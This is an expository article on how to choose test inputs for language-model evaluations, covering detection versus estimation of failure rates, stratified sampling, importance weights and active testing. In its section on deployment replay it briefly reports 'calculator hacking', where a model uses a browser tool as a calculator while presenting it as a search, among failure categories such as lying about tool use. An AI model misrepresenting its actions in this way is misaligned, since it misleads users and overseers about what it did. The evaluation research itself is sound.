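# Choosing test inputs for AI evaluation: finding a failure versus measuring how often it happens

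## Two purposes of a test: finding a failure and measuring how often it happens

An evaluation of a language model is a test in which an evaluator gives the model a set of inputs and marks each response. Developers run evaluations before they release a model, and government institutes, outside researchers and companies that build products on the model run their own. A *test input* is usually a prompt, the text the model responds to. For a model that works as an agent, it also includes a task environment, such as a code repository or a mock online shop.

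Each test takes computing time and the time of whoever marks the response, which can be an expert's hour if the response is a medical opinion or a long piece of code. An evaluator therefore has to work within a limit, in the simplest case a maximum number of tests, and needs a rule for choosing which inputs to give the model and how many times to give each. That rule is the *design* of the evaluation, and the right design depends on what the evaluator wants to learn. An evaluator who wants to know whether a user could ever talk a chatbot into revealing another customer's data does well to try the strangest and most hostile prompts available. Measuring how often the chatbot reveals such data in a normal week requires a very large number of normal prompts.

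### What one test measures

A language model usually writes by repeatedly computing a probability for every possible next fragment of text and sampling one, so the same prompt can produce a correct answer on one run and a wrong one on the next. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) treats each response, for a fixed model, prompt and sampling settings, as an independent random trial, like the toss of a biased coin. The evaluator defines what counts as a failure, such as a wrong sum, a made-up citation or a recipe for a poison, and a judge decides whether each response is one. The judge may be a person, a program that checks the answer, or a second model with marking instructions.

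The *failure probability* of an input is the share of responses to it that the judge would mark as failures if the evaluator could run it indefinitely. Conventional benchmarks run each prompt once, which gives a poor estimate of this probability. An input with a failure probability of 0.2 will produce no failures in five runs about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) studies such prompts, which show no failure in the first few runs but may fail in later ones.

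People do not send all inputs equally often. The *usage distribution* describes how often each kind of input occurs in the use that the evaluator cares about, which might be all traffic to a public chatbot or only the questions that nurses ask in one hospital. The *failure rate* is the average failure probability over that distribution. If input x makes up a share Q(x) of use and has failure probability p(x), the failure rate is

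θ = Σ Q(x) · p(x),

with the sum running over all inputs. A model has as many failure rates as it has usage distributions. Someone who quotes a failure rate without naming the use has left out half of the statement.

Suppose the evaluator picks n inputs at random from the usage distribution and takes one response to each. Each test scores 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, and the long-run average score is the true failure rate, θ. The *variance* of a result is its average squared distance from θ. It is θ(1 − θ) for a single test and θ(1 − θ)/n for the share of failures among n tests. The square root of the variance of that share is its *standard error*, which is roughly how far the observed share typically is from the true rate. Halving the standard error takes four times as many tests.

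The same set-up gives the chance of seeing any failure at all. One random test passes with probability 1 − θ, and n independent tests all pass with probability (1 − θ)ⁿ, so

chance of at least one failure in n tests = 1 − (1 − θ)ⁿ.

If the evaluator spends all n tests on inputs with one failure probability p, then p takes the place of θ.

### Detection and estimation

An evaluator with a *detection objective* wants to decide whether a stated failure, difference or change is present. A good design is very likely to detect it if it is present and unlikely to produce a false positive if it is not. An evaluator with an *estimation objective* wants a quantity, such as a failure rate or an ability, with a known margin of error. Statisticians call the exact quantity being estimated the *estimand*. "The share of replies that this judge would mark as deceptive, over last March's English-language chats,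 at the default settings" is specific enough to be an estimand, but "how often the model lies" is too loose.

A positive detection result is easy to defend. One real failure shows that the failure can happen, whether the evaluator guessed the input, took it from a forum or found it by running an attack program overnight. The judge has to be right about only one response, which a person can read. But the result doesn't show how often the failure happens. A negative result is less valuable, because its value depends on how likely the test was to bring out the failure if it existed.

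An estimate of the failure rate supports a claim about untested inputs. A rate of 0.003 means about 3,000 failures in the next million messages if use stays the same, and a developer can compare that number with last year's model or with the cost of a fix. Estimating a rate requires more than finding a failure does. The evaluator has to know how likely each input was to enter the test, and the assumed usage distribution has to resemble real use. The judge's mistakes also have to be rare compared with the failures. If the judge wrongly flags one good response in 200, a true rate of 0.003 will look like 0.008, and running more tests will not correct this error.

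### One hundred tests, spent two ways

Take a model whose users send two kinds of prompt. Ordinary prompts make up 99% of use and fail with probability 0.001. Unusual prompts make up the remaining 1% and fail with probability 0.2. The failure rate is

0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.2 = 0.00099 + 0.002 = 0.00299,

or about three failures in a thousand responses. Two thirds of the failures come from one hundredth of the use.

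Suppose an evaluator can run 100 tests, with one response each. If the inputs are random draws from use, the chance of seeing at least one failure is 1 − 0.99701¹⁰⁰, or about 26%. If all 100 inputs are unusual prompts, the chance is 1 − 0.8¹⁰⁰, which is less than 1 by about two parts in ten billion. To have at least a 95% chance of seeing a failure, the evaluator would need 14 unusual prompts or about a thousand random draws from use.

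| Where the 100 tests go | Chance of at least one failure | Expected share of failures |
|---|---|---|
| Random draws from use | 26% | 0.003 |
| Ordinary prompts only | 10% | 0.001 |
| Unusual prompts only | almost 100% | 0.2 |

The last row is clearly the best for detecting a failure, but it greatly overestimates the failure rate. Its expected share of failures is 0.2, about 67 times the true rate of 0.00299. More tests would in a way make this worse, because they would shrink the standard error around the wrong number. 100 tests on unusual prompts give a standard error of 0.04 and a decent measurement of a different estimand, the failure probability of unusual prompts. An evaluator who knew that these prompts make up 1% of use could use this measurement to help estimate the overall failure rate, but deciding how to split the 100 tests between the two kinds of prompt for that purpose requires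 a separate calculation.

Tests drawn at random from actual use give an unbiased estimate of the failure rate, but 100 of them are far too few to measure a rate of 0.3%. The standard error is about 0.55 percentage points, nearly twice the rate itself. With 100 tests, the observed rate can only be a whole-number percentage, so the evaluator will report either zero or at least three times the true rate. If the true rate were above 3%, a run with no failures would happen less than one time in twenty, so such a run is evidence that the rate is lower than that. But that bound is ten times the actual rate. Reducing the standard error to a tenth of the rate would take about 33,000 tests.

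So the 100 tests that settle whether the failure exists are nearly useless for estimating how often it happens, and the other 100 are weak for both purposes. The example favors the search, though, because the evaluator knew in advance which prompts were dangerous.

### Debug testing and operational testing

In the 1990s, software engineers disagreed about how to choose test inputs. Most tried to provoke failures with extreme values, heavy loads, and at least one input for every branch of the code. A minority preferred to imitate normal use and see what failed. The Cleanroom method of software development, an extreme case of the second approach, generally left out tests designed to find bugs, and the testing expert Boris Beizer attacked it for leading to false confidence. Studies that compared the two approaches mostly scored them by the chance that a set of tests would reveal at least one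 failure.

Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues (1998), in *Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability*, thought that this score did not measure what a developer wants. In what they call *debug testing*, the tester picks inputs that seem likely to fail. In *operational testing*, the tester picks inputs at random from the operational profile, an older name for the usage distribution. Their program is simpler than a language model because it always gives the same result on the same input, so every failure probability is 0 or 1. The formula for the failure rate θ is otherwise the one above. They define the program's reliability over N uses as (1 − θ)ᴺ, the chance of no failure in those N uses.

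A test can be judged by whether it finds failures or by how well it measures their rate. Frankl and colleagues used a third criterion, the failure rate that remains after the developer has repaired whatever the tests revealed. They define a *failure region* as a set of failing inputs for which some change to the program fixes exactly those inputs. They prefer this term to "fault" because two programmers can fix the same misbehaviour with different changes, and there is no fact about which line was faulty. Each region has a probability q that a random input from use falls in it, which is the region's contribution to the failure rate, and a detection rate d, which is the probability that a debug test falls in it.

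Suppose a system has a single failure region, which each debug test hits with probability d and each operational test hits with probability q. The region goes undetected through n debug tests with probability (1 − d)ⁿ, so the expected failure rate after repair is q(1 − d)ⁿ. After n operational tests, it is q(1 − q)ⁿ. Debug testing is therefore better if d is larger than q, meaning that the tester's guesses hit the region more often than random samples from use. If the two kinds of test require different amounts of time or money, the better kind (for small d and q) is the one with the higher detection rate times the number of tests the budget allows. For example, if a debug test takes an expert as long as fifty automatic operational tests, it has to be more than fifty times as likely to hit the region for debug testing to be better.

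Real programs have many failure regions, and there the result is less obvious. The expected failure rate after n debug tests is now

Σ qᵢ(1 − dᵢ)ⁿ,

and for operational testing qᵢ replaces dᵢ inside the bracket. If d is at least as large as q for every region, debug testing wins again. Frankl and colleagues call this a very strong assumption, and suspect that most testers make it without noticing. Once it fails, everything depends on which regions the debug tests hit. For a fixed total detection rate, it never pays to be better at finding a small region than at finding a larger one, and a tester with a single test to spend should aim entirely at the largest.

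The two-class example shows both outcomes, if we generously assume that finding one failure in a class leads to a repair of the whole class. One hundred tests on unusual prompts will find a failure in that class, and the repair lowers the overall failure rate from 0.00299 to 0.00099. One hundred random draws from use will probably find nothing, so they leave an expected rate of about 0.0025. Debug testing does much better in this case. Now suppose unusual prompts make up one in 10,000 of use instead of one in 100, with everything else unchanged. The hundred tests on unusual prompts still lead to a complete repair of that class, but the overall rate only falls from 0.00102 to 0.00100. Random draws now leave a lower expected rate, 0.00092, because they sometimes find the failure in ordinary prompts, where nearly all failures now occur.

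Frankl and colleagues use the term "debugger's nightmare" for testing that continues with apparent success while the program hardly improves. In one of their numerical examples, a program has one large failure region with q = 0.01 and five small ones with q = 0.001 each, so its failure rate is 0.015. The developer wants to reduce the rate to 0.01, which requires finding either the large region or all five small ones. The debug tester divides the inputs into six groups, one around each region, and runs one test in each. The tester is very good at finding the small regions, with a detection rate of 0.5 for each, but no better than chance at finding the large one. Debug testing has a 97% probability of finding at least one failure, compared with 9% for six operational tests, but only a 4.1% probability of reaching the target, compared with 5.8%. Operational testing is more likely to reach the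 target because any of its six tests could hit the large region, whereas only one of the debug tester's tests could.

The average failure rate after repair was still slightly better for the debug tester in that example (0.0124 against 0.0144), so which method is better depends on whether the developer cares about the average or the target. It can also depend on the number of tests. Another of their examples has one large region that the debug tester finds easily and nineteen small ones that the tester hardly ever finds. Debug testing delivers a slightly better program after 400 tests, the two methods are equal at about 1,318, and operational testing is much better after 10,000. They describe this example as contrived.

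A companion analysis, *Comparing the Effectiveness of Testing Methods in Improving Programs* (Pizza and Strigini, 1998), accounts for the fact that a tester never knows which failure regions a given program has. It models a population of programs, each with a random selection of possible regions, some large and some small, and assumes that debug testing detects every region at the same rate. The first debug test was slightly more likely to hit a failure than the first operational test (0.00256 against 0.00236), but the operational test brought about twelve times the expected improvement because the failures it found were mostly the large ones. Debug testing caught up on average after 16,384 tests. Even then, about 10% of the debug-tested programs still had a large failure region, while practically none of the operationally tested ones did. On these numbers, a developer who fears an occasional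 terrible release more than a mediocre average would choose operational testing.

All of this assumes that failure regions do not overlap, repairs are perfect, and the judge never misses a failure. Of these assumptions, perfect repair fits language models least well. A programmer can correct one line and leave the rest of the program alone, whereas further training on a few bad answers may change behaviour on unrelated prompts, or correct the tested wording but not its paraphrases. The warning about unimportant failures does not depend on perfect repair, because it follows from the weights in the sum.

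Debug testing can still be useful when it is the wrong way to measure the failure rate. If a program fails extremely rarely in use, operational testing has almost no chance of producing a failure to repair, and Frankl and colleagues concede that debug testing is then the only hope of improving the program. But they argue that it cannot demonstrate the improvement, because its results have no fixed relation to the failure rate. When it stops finding failures, the tester may only have run out of good ideas.

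### The same division in tests of AI systems

Engineers who test self-driving cars and aircraft software divide the work in a similar way. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) lists three tasks: find any failure (which engineers call falsification), find the most likely failure, and estimate the probability that a failure will occur. The second task ranks failures by how probable their circumstances are, which is meant to keep the search away from trivial ones. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023) argues that testers can concentrate on the third task and accomplish the other two along the way, because a method that maps where the system fails will also find failures and can identify the most likely one. This is a fair claim about a method that steers its tests towards failures and corrects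 its estimate for the steering. With a small number of tests, plain sampling from use can't be relied on to accomplish all three tasks, as the 26% in the example shows.

The best direct comparison for language models comes from OpenAI. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took de-identified conversations from users of an earlier model, kept each conversation up to a randomly chosen user message, and had a new model write the next reply. A grader model then counted the failures in 20 categories, from disallowed sexual content to lying about the use of tools. This is operational testing, with inputs drawn from an earlier model's usage. They compared it with a fairly realistic form of debug testing, which used the company's "Challenging Prompts", real user prompts that had led earlier models to misbehave.

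The comparison covered cases where a failure's real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. The replayed conversations correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of 13 cases, while the challenging prompts did so in 7 of 13, about the same as chance. Thirteen cases is a small sample, and the company was evaluating its own method. Still, the weak result for the challenging prompts makes sense, because prompts that caused older models to fail measure whether those particular weaknesses persist, and a new model may have others.

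The estimates of the rates were less impressive. GPT-5.4 was the only model for which the researchers fixed their predictions before looking at the outcome. For that model, replay gave more accurate estimates than the challenging prompts in 6 of 9 categories. It was more accurate than a forecast of no change in 11 of 20 categories, but its overall score was no better. Its largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a browser tool as a calculator while presenting the action as a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 turns and the real figure was 35.2, about 21 times higher. Williams and colleagues trace this error mainly to differences between the simulated environment and the live one, and much less to the choice of conversations. A good estimate therefore requires the model to respond under the conditions of real use, as well as a representative sample of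 inputs.

Replay also has a lower limit, which OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) puts at about one failure in 200,000 messages in these experiments. According to the paper, a failure that occurs once in ten million conversations will probably not appear in a sample of a million. The formula for at least one failure gives the chance that it appears as just under 10%. For such failures, OpenAI still relies on red-teaming, in which people or programs deliberately attack the model.

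Published results now tend to separate the two kinds of number, though a hurried reader can still confuse them. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) has separate headings for challenging and representative prompts. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for the company's current flagship model, reports scores on prompts selected because existing models handled them badly, and states that the error rates do not represent average traffic. Someone who reads a 20% failure score on such a set as "one conversation in five" makes the same kind of mistake as in the 67-fold example, but nobody outside the company can work out how large the error is.

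The factor stays unknown because the usage distribution is private. OpenAI acknowledges on its alignment blog that outside evaluators generally cannot see real user conversations. They can instead use public collections such as WildChat. When OpenAI's researchers replayed 100,000 WildChat conversations, the forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 using the company's own recent data. This loss of accuracy is tolerable for many purposes, and it does not affect outsiders who only want to prove that a failure exists. That may be one reason why independent work on AI safety demonstrates failures much more often than it measures their rates.

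### Three detection problems

"Detecting a failure" can itself mean several different jobs, and a design that suits one of them can be worthless for another.

Sometimes the evaluator has to decide between stated hypotheses. Suppose the developer of the model in the example says that a patch has cut the failure probability on unusual prompts from 0.2 to 0.02. Ordinary prompts cannot check this claim, because the model fails on them with probability 0.001 whether or not the patch worked. Twenty tests on unusual prompts are informative, but a single failure is no longer enough to tell whether the patch worked, because the patched model would fail at least once in about a third of such runs. The useful inputs are those on which the two hypotheses predict different results, and the strength of the evidence depends on how much better one hypothesis predicts the observed results than the other.

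When searching for an unknown trigger, the evaluator doesn't know beforehand which inputs matter. In the example, the evaluator would not know that unusual prompts form a class, let alone that the model fails on one in five of them. The evaluator therefore has to use each result to choose the next input, and keep deciding whether to test inputs similar to those that failed or try different ones. *ProbeLLM* (2026) describes a search of this type, which aims to discover failure modes rather than individual failure cases. A failure case is one input that the model gets wrong, while a failure mode is a recurring pattern of failures with a common cause. If a model gets fifty rewordings of one trick question wrong, those are fifty failure cases but possibly a single failure mode.

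A test can also be used to detect that a model has changed. Providers update models without changing their names, and a company that depends on one may want to know when its behaviour shifts. A failure is not evidence of a change if the old model failed on the same input just as often. The evaluator needs inputs on which the old model's failure probability is well known and likely to change with an update, and has to give them to the model repeatedly. Repeated checks also make a false alarm more likely. If a weekly check has a 5% chance of raising a false alarm, a year of independent checks on a model that never changes will raise at least one with probability 1 − 0.95⁵², or 93%.

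## Choosing inputs to estimate a failure rate

Randomly sampling prompts from actual use is the baseline for judging other ways of estimating a failure rate. It gives an *unbiased* estimate, meaning that the results would average out to the true rate over many repetitions of the test, and it requires no theory about where the model fails. But for the model that fails on 0.1% of ordinary prompts and 20% of unusual ones, 100 random prompts give a standard error of 0.0055, which is larger than the true rate of 0.003. A better design has to reduce this error without introducing bias.

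### Dividing the inputs into classes

Part of the error is luck in the mix of inputs. One hundred random draws contain one unusual prompt on average, but 37% of such samples contain none and 26% contain two or more. An evaluator who can tell the two kinds of prompt apart, and knows how much of use each makes up, can remove this luck with *stratified sampling*. The evaluator fixes the number of tests for each class (statisticians say "stratum"), draws inputs at random within the class, and combines the results in proportion to use:

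estimated rate = Σ Qᵢ · fᵢ,

where Qᵢ is the share of use that class i makes up and fᵢ is the share of its nᵢ tests that fail.

The factor Qᵢ makes unequal testing harmless. One hundred tests on unusual prompts alone overestimated the failure rate 67-fold because every failure counted in full. In the stratified estimate a class counts only for its share of use, however many tests it receives, so the evaluator can look for the split with the smallest error. The variance of the estimate is

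Σ Qᵢ²σᵢ² / nᵢ,

where σᵢ = √(pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)) is the standard deviation of a single test in class i. It is 0.4 for unusual prompts and about 0.032 for ordinary ones.

One way to find the best split is to assign tests one at a time, each to the class where it reduces the variance most. A class with nᵢ tests contributes Qᵢ²σᵢ²/nᵢ to the variance, and one more test lowers that by Qᵢ²σᵢ²/(nᵢ(nᵢ + 1)). *TS-Neyman* (Morikawa, Pervin and Kim, 2026) shows that choosing each test this way, without planning ahead, gives the best overall split for every budget. After enough tests, the reductions are about equal in all classes, so nᵢ is roughly proportional to Qᵢσᵢ, the class's share of use times its standard deviation. This is *Neyman allocation*, which the statistician Jerzy Neyman published in 1934. The standard error is then (Σ Qᵢσᵢ)/√n.

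In the example, Qσ is 0.99 × 0.0316 = 0.0313 for ordinary prompts and 0.01 × 0.4 = 0.004 for unusual ones, so about 89 of 100 tests should go to ordinary prompts and 11 to unusual ones.

| Split of the 100 tests | Ordinary | Unusual | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random draws from use | about 99 | about 1 | 0.0055 |
| Fixed in proportion to use | 99 | 1 | 0.0051 |
| Equal | 50 | 50 | 0.0045 |
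| Neyman allocation | 89 | 11 | 0.0035 |
| Mostly unusual | 10 | 90 | 0.0099 |

To estimate the failure rate, an evaluator should give 11 of the 100 tests to unusual prompts, which is eleven times their share of use. An evaluator who only wanted to see a failure would give them all 100, because they are the most likely to fail. As the last row shows, giving them 90 tests makes the error in the estimated rate nearly twice that of plain random sampling.

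Even the best split of the 100 tests leaves a standard error larger than the failure rate itself. Reducing the standard error to a tenth of the rate would take about 14,000 tests, compared with 33,000 for random draws. Nearly 90% of the remaining variance comes from the ordinary prompts. In 91% of runs, the 89 ordinary tests produce no failures, and the estimate is around 0.002, a third too low. In the other runs, even one ordinary failure adds 0.011 to the estimate, making it several times too high. No split of 100 tests between these two classes can avoid this problem. Avoiding it would require dividing the ordinary prompts further, to separate the few that fail from the rest.

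The rule also handles unequal costs. If a test in class i costs cᵢ, Morikawa and colleagues give the best split as proportional to Qᵢσᵢ/√cᵢ. For example, if an expert has to mark the unusual responses, and this makes each unusual test cost four times as much as an ordinary one, the number of unusual tests per ordinary test should halve.

### When the spread within a class is unknown

Neyman allocation requires σᵢ, which depends on the failure probability pᵢ that the evaluator is trying to measure. Evaluators usually run a small pilot first, testing each class a few times to estimate σᵢ, and then use those estimates to allocate the remaining tests.

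When failures are rare, a pilot can give a badly wrong estimate of the standard deviation. There is a 99% chance that ten ordinary prompts will all pass, which makes the estimate zero. If the evaluator accepts that estimate and follows the formula, every remaining test goes to the unusual prompts. With ten pilot tests in each class, this produces the worst split in the table.

*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) avoids this by adding one imaginary test to each pilot of ten and counting it as half right and half wrong. Ten clean ordinary tests then suggest a failure probability of 0.045 instead of zero. This is 45 times too high, but the mistake is on the safe side, since it keeps the tests flowing to the class that makes up nearly all of use. If two of the ten unusual prompts fail in the pilot, the final split is 88 to 12. (That it lands so close to the optimum is partly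 luck, because the pilot had already given the unusual prompts nearly all the tests they needed.)

Morikawa and colleagues propose a rule that, before each test, randomly draws a standard deviation for every class from the values that are plausible given the results so far. It then picks the class where one more test would help most if the drawn values were true. A class with few tests has a wide range of plausible values, so the rule occasionally draws a high one and tests that class again. On CivilComments, a collection of online comments, they compared the rule with an "oracle" that is given the true standard deviations. The rule's error stayed within about 8% of the oracle's, and its mean squared error was 7% to 14% lower than that of an equal split. Rules that treated estimates from small pilots as exact could do more than ten times worse.

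So an equal split is a reasonable fallback. *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs* (2026) credits Cai and Rafi with showing that noise in a small pilot can make estimated Neyman allocation less efficient than a balanced one. This risk grows with the number of classes. *Position* (2025) goes as far as treating every question as its own class, and gives more of the model queries to questions on which performance varies most. With that many classes, the pilot may use up much of the budget.

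### Importance weights

Classes are a coarse tool. An evaluator may have a separate guess for each input, based on its topic, its length or how a similar model handled it. To use such guesses, let the design select input x with probability g(x) at each draw, where use would select it with probability Q(x). The *importance weight* of the input is

w(x) = Q(x) / g(x).

The evaluator multiplies the score of each test by the weight of its input and averages the products.

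Suppose the model fails on 0.2 of unusual prompts and 0.001 of ordinary ones, and the evaluator selects an unusual prompt with probability 1/8 instead of 1/100. Unusual prompts then enter the test 12.5 times too often, so a failure on one counts as 0.08 of a failure. Ordinary prompts enter slightly too rarely, with probability 0.875 instead of 0.99, so a failure on one counts as 1.13. On average, a test contributes 0.125 × 0.2 × 0.08 = 0.002 from unusual prompts and 0.875 × 0.001 × 1.13 = 0.00099 from ordinary ones, and the sum is the true failure rate. If g(x) is the probability of selecting prompt x for the test and Q(x) is its probability in use, this weighting works for any g that is above zero wherever the model can fail in use, because g(x) · Q(x)/g(x) = Q(x). *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) states this condition on g explicitly.

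Since every permitted g gives the right average, the evaluator can choose it purely for precision. The variance after n draws is

(Σ Q(x)² p(x) / g(x) − θ²) / n,

which is smallest when g(x) is proportional to Q(x)·√p(x). In the two-class example this rule yields the probability of 1/8 used above. The standard error is 0.0036, practically the same as with Neyman allocation.

Much of the literature uses a slightly different rule, with g(x) proportional to Q(x)·p(x). This rule is correct when each input either always fails or never does, because p is then 0 or 1 and √p equals p. The evaluator would draw only failing inputs, each with weight θ, and a single test would give the exact failure rate. But if an input fails only some of the time, the rule over-samples the worst inputs. In the example, two thirds of the tests would use unusual prompts, and the standard error would be 0.0055, the same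 as with random sampling.

Both rules need the failure probabilities, which the evaluator doesn't know before running the test. In practice the evaluator estimates them with a *surrogate*, a model that takes less compute to run and predicts how the tested model will do on inputs not yet tested. The surrogate might be a smaller language model that answers the same questions, with disagreement between the two models treated as a sign of likely failure. The estimated failure rate is unbiased even if the surrogate is wrong, because the weights depend only on the selection probabilities, which the evaluator knows exactly. However, wrong predictions increase the variance of the estimate.

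A surrogate's wrong predictions can make the estimate much less precise than random sampling would. Suppose all the failures among ordinary prompts come from one kind of question, which makes up about a thousandth of use and always fails. The surrogate wrongly predicts that the system will answer these questions correctly, and selects them a hundred times less often than they occur, so each has a weight of 100. In 999 out of 1,000 evaluations of 100 tests, no such question is selected, and the evaluator misses a third of the failures without any sign of it in the results. In the remaining evaluation, a single failure with weight 100 pushes the estimated failure rate above 100%. The estimate is still correct on average over all the evaluations, but that doesn't help someone who runs only one. These questions alone raise the standard error to at least 0.031, about six times that of random sampling.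 Because the observed results usually include none of them, a margin of error computed from those results will usually be too small.

The standard precaution is to keep the selection probabilities from falling too low. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* mixes the chosen distribution with the original one. If a fifth of the draws come straight from use, no weight can exceed five. Setting a floor at a tenth of an input's share of use caps the weights at ten, and in the example reduces the standard error from 0.031 to about 0.010. That is better, though still worse than having no surrogate at all. (Failures far rarer than one in a thousand need more elaborate forms of importance sampling.)

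### Active testing

Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues (2021), in *Active Testing*, turned these pieces into a general procedure for evaluating models. Researchers already had methods for choosing which training examples to label, and Kossen and colleagues argued that test labels deserve the same care because they cost just as much. A *label* here is the correct answer to an input, which the evaluator needs in order to mark the model's response. The procedure starts from a pool of N unlabelled inputs and a budget of M labels:

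1. The surrogate predicts the correct answer to every input in the pool. Comparing its prediction with the tested model's response gives each input an acquisition score, the loss that the evaluator should expect there. For pass/fail marking, the loss is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise.
2. The evaluator divides the scores by their sum, so that they become probabilities, and draws one input at random from those not yet labelled.
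3. An expert labels the input. The evaluator records the loss and the probability with which the draw selected this input.
4. If the budget allows, the evaluator retrains the surrogate with the new label. The steps then repeat until M inputs have labels.
5. The evaluator computes a weighted average of the recorded losses.

The draw in step 2 has to be random. If it always took the highest-scoring input, every other input would have a selection probability of zero, and no weight can correct for that.

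Ordinary importance weights don't quite fit step 5, because the evaluator never labels the same input twice and the remaining pool shrinks with each draw. Kossen and colleagues therefore used the *levelled unbiased risk estimator*, or LURE, which Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth had introduced for choosing training data. If ℓₘ is the loss on the m-th labelled input and qₘ is the probability with which the draw selected it, the estimate is

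(1/M) Σ vₘℓₘ, with vₘ = 1 + (N − M)/(N − m) · (1/((N − m + 1)qₘ) − 1).

At step m there are N − m + 1 inputs left. If the next input is drawn uniformly, each has probability 1/(N − m + 1), so the bracket is zero, the weight is 1 and LURE reduces to a plain average. An input that the surrogate made more likely to be selected than under a uniform draw gets a weight below 1, and one that it made less likely gets a weight above 1. The fraction in front weakens the correction as the budget approaches the size of the pool, since there is less to correct for. With a pool of 1,000 and a budget of 100, an input selected first at five times the uniform probability has a weight of 0.28, and one selected first at a tenth of the uniform probability has a weight of 9.1. The formula includes the budget M, so the evaluator has to fix it in advance and can't stop when the estimate looks good.

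Kossen and colleagues tested the method on image classifiers. For the same precision, active testing needed about a quarter as many labels as random sampling on the simpler image datasets, and about half as many on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred categories. Most of the gain depended on the surrogate. The easiest option is to use the tested model as its own surrogate and sample the inputs it is unsure about. For one standard network, this did worse than random sampling because the model was confidently wrong on some images, so its uncertainty didn't help find them. A random forest, a much simpler kind of model, was the best surrogate for that network because it made different mistakes.

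A year later, the same team proposed an alternative in *Active Surrogate Estimators* (Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues, 2022). This method drops the weights and uses the surrogate to predict the loss on every input in the pool, with the labels used only to improve the surrogate. It avoids a weakness of adaptive weighting, in which bad weights from early draws, made before the surrogate has learned much, stay in the average until the end. However, the surrogate's errors now go directly into the estimate, which is no longer unbiased.

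### Results on language models

Retraining a surrogate after every label takes too much compute if the surrogate is a large language model. In *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025) found that retraining was also unnecessary. They put a small set of labelled examples (usually 50) into the surrogate's prompt once and left it unchanged. They mainly tested the 7-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2, on five kinds of text classification, such as telling positive from negative film reviews. The baseline was uniform random sampling from the same pool, with an adjustment for the labels in the surrogate's prompt.

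Across four of the tasks, and budgets of up to 400 labels, the squared error of the estimate was 32% lower than with random sampling in the median case. Squared error is roughly inversely proportional to the number of tests, so the same accuracy would take about a third fewer labels than random sampling. The small Llama worked well as a surrogate for the large one in most settings. However, the quantity estimated was the average logarithmic loss, which penalizes a confident mistake much more than a hesitant one, so the 32% gain may not carry over to a count of failures.

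Active testing did not always beat random sampling. When the large Llama served as its own surrogate on film reviews, with examples in both prompts, active testing was clearly worse, with more than three times the squared error at 400 labels. Berrada and colleagues traced this to wrong labels in the data. The model was confident and usually right about the mislabeled reviews, so they had low selection probabilities, but the wrong labels gave them very large losses. Of the 45 reviews with the highest losses, three quarters were mislabeled, and active testing recovered once the researchers filtered out the high-loss reviews. On MMLU, a harder set of exam questions, the small Llama answered only 42% of questions correctly, and using it as a surrogate for the large one gave no advantage over random sampling.

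*Generative Active Testing* (Anantha Ramakrishnan, Saeedi and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to medical and science questions by rewriting each multiple-choice question as a statement to judge true or false. It reports an estimation error about 40% lower than random sampling for Llama 3.1 8B, but that figure is for the best of nine selection rules. Averaged over three sets of questions, seven of the nine did worse than random sampling, so an evaluator who had to pick a rule in advance could easily have picked a bad one. Even the obvious rule of sampling where the model's answer is most uncertain had nearly twice the error of random sampling.

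Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, suspect that the weights are the problem when models write out whole answers. They tried LURE with two measures of the surrogate's uncertainty on four benchmarks, and neither beat random sampling on any of them. They think that questions hard for the surrogate are often not hard for the tested model, or the reverse, and that each mismatch produces a large weight. They therefore returned to sampling by class.

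In this method, a smaller model answers every question in the pool ten times. The evaluator groups each question's answers by meaning and computes their *semantic entropy*, which is zero if all ten agree and grows as they differ more. Questions with zero entropy form one class, and the rest are sorted by entropy into four classes of equal size. Each class gets a number of labels proportional to its size times √(p(1 − p)) + 0.75, where p is the average share of a question's answers that agree with the most common one. The evaluator draws questions at random within each class and weights the results by class size, which keeps the estimate unbiased even if the smaller model is a poor surrogate.

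Because the constant is 0.75 and the square root never exceeds 0.5, the most heavily sampled class gets at most 1.67 times as many labels per question as the least heavily sampled one. This cap prevents any question from getting a dangerously large weight, but it also limits the gains. With 70 labels, the mean squared error was up to 28% lower than with uniform sampling. The method matched the precision of uniform sampling with 144 labels instead of 200 on MMLU-Redux, a cleaned-up version of MMLU, and with 22 instead of 30 on a set of graduate science questions, where GPT-5.4 Nano was the surrogate for GPT-5.4. Across four benchmarks, it saved an average of 22.9% of labels.

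With these classes, a better split of the labels would not have helped much. On MMLU-Redux, Liu and colleagues kept the classes fixed and compared their split with one based on the true spread in each class. Their split had 83.7% of the squared error of uniform sampling, compared with 82.8% for the split based on true spreads and 91.4% for a split in proportion to class size. Differences of a few points are probably noise, since at 100 labels their split had a lower error than the one based on true spreads, which should be the best possible. The gain is limited because a typical class still mixes questions the model gets right with questions it gets wrong. A surrogate that sorted the questions more cleanly could therefore save more labels.

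The failure rates in these experiments were all far above three in a thousand. In Berrada and colleagues' tasks, the Llama models were wrong on 4% to 89% of inputs. When failures are rarer, knowing where to look helps more, so a good surrogate could save far more testing, but a single failure it neglected would also do more harm to the estimate.

### Correcting with a second model's predictions

A cheap model can also help after the inputs have been chosen. Suppose a second language model marks every response in the pool, including those that no expert will see. Its marks contain errors, but the evaluator knows their exact average over the pool. If the second model flags 8% of the responses in the expert's sample and only 5% in the whole pool, the sample probably contains too many failures, and the evaluator can lower the estimate:

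corrected estimate = average expert mark in the sample − λ · (average cheap mark in the sample − average cheap mark in the pool).

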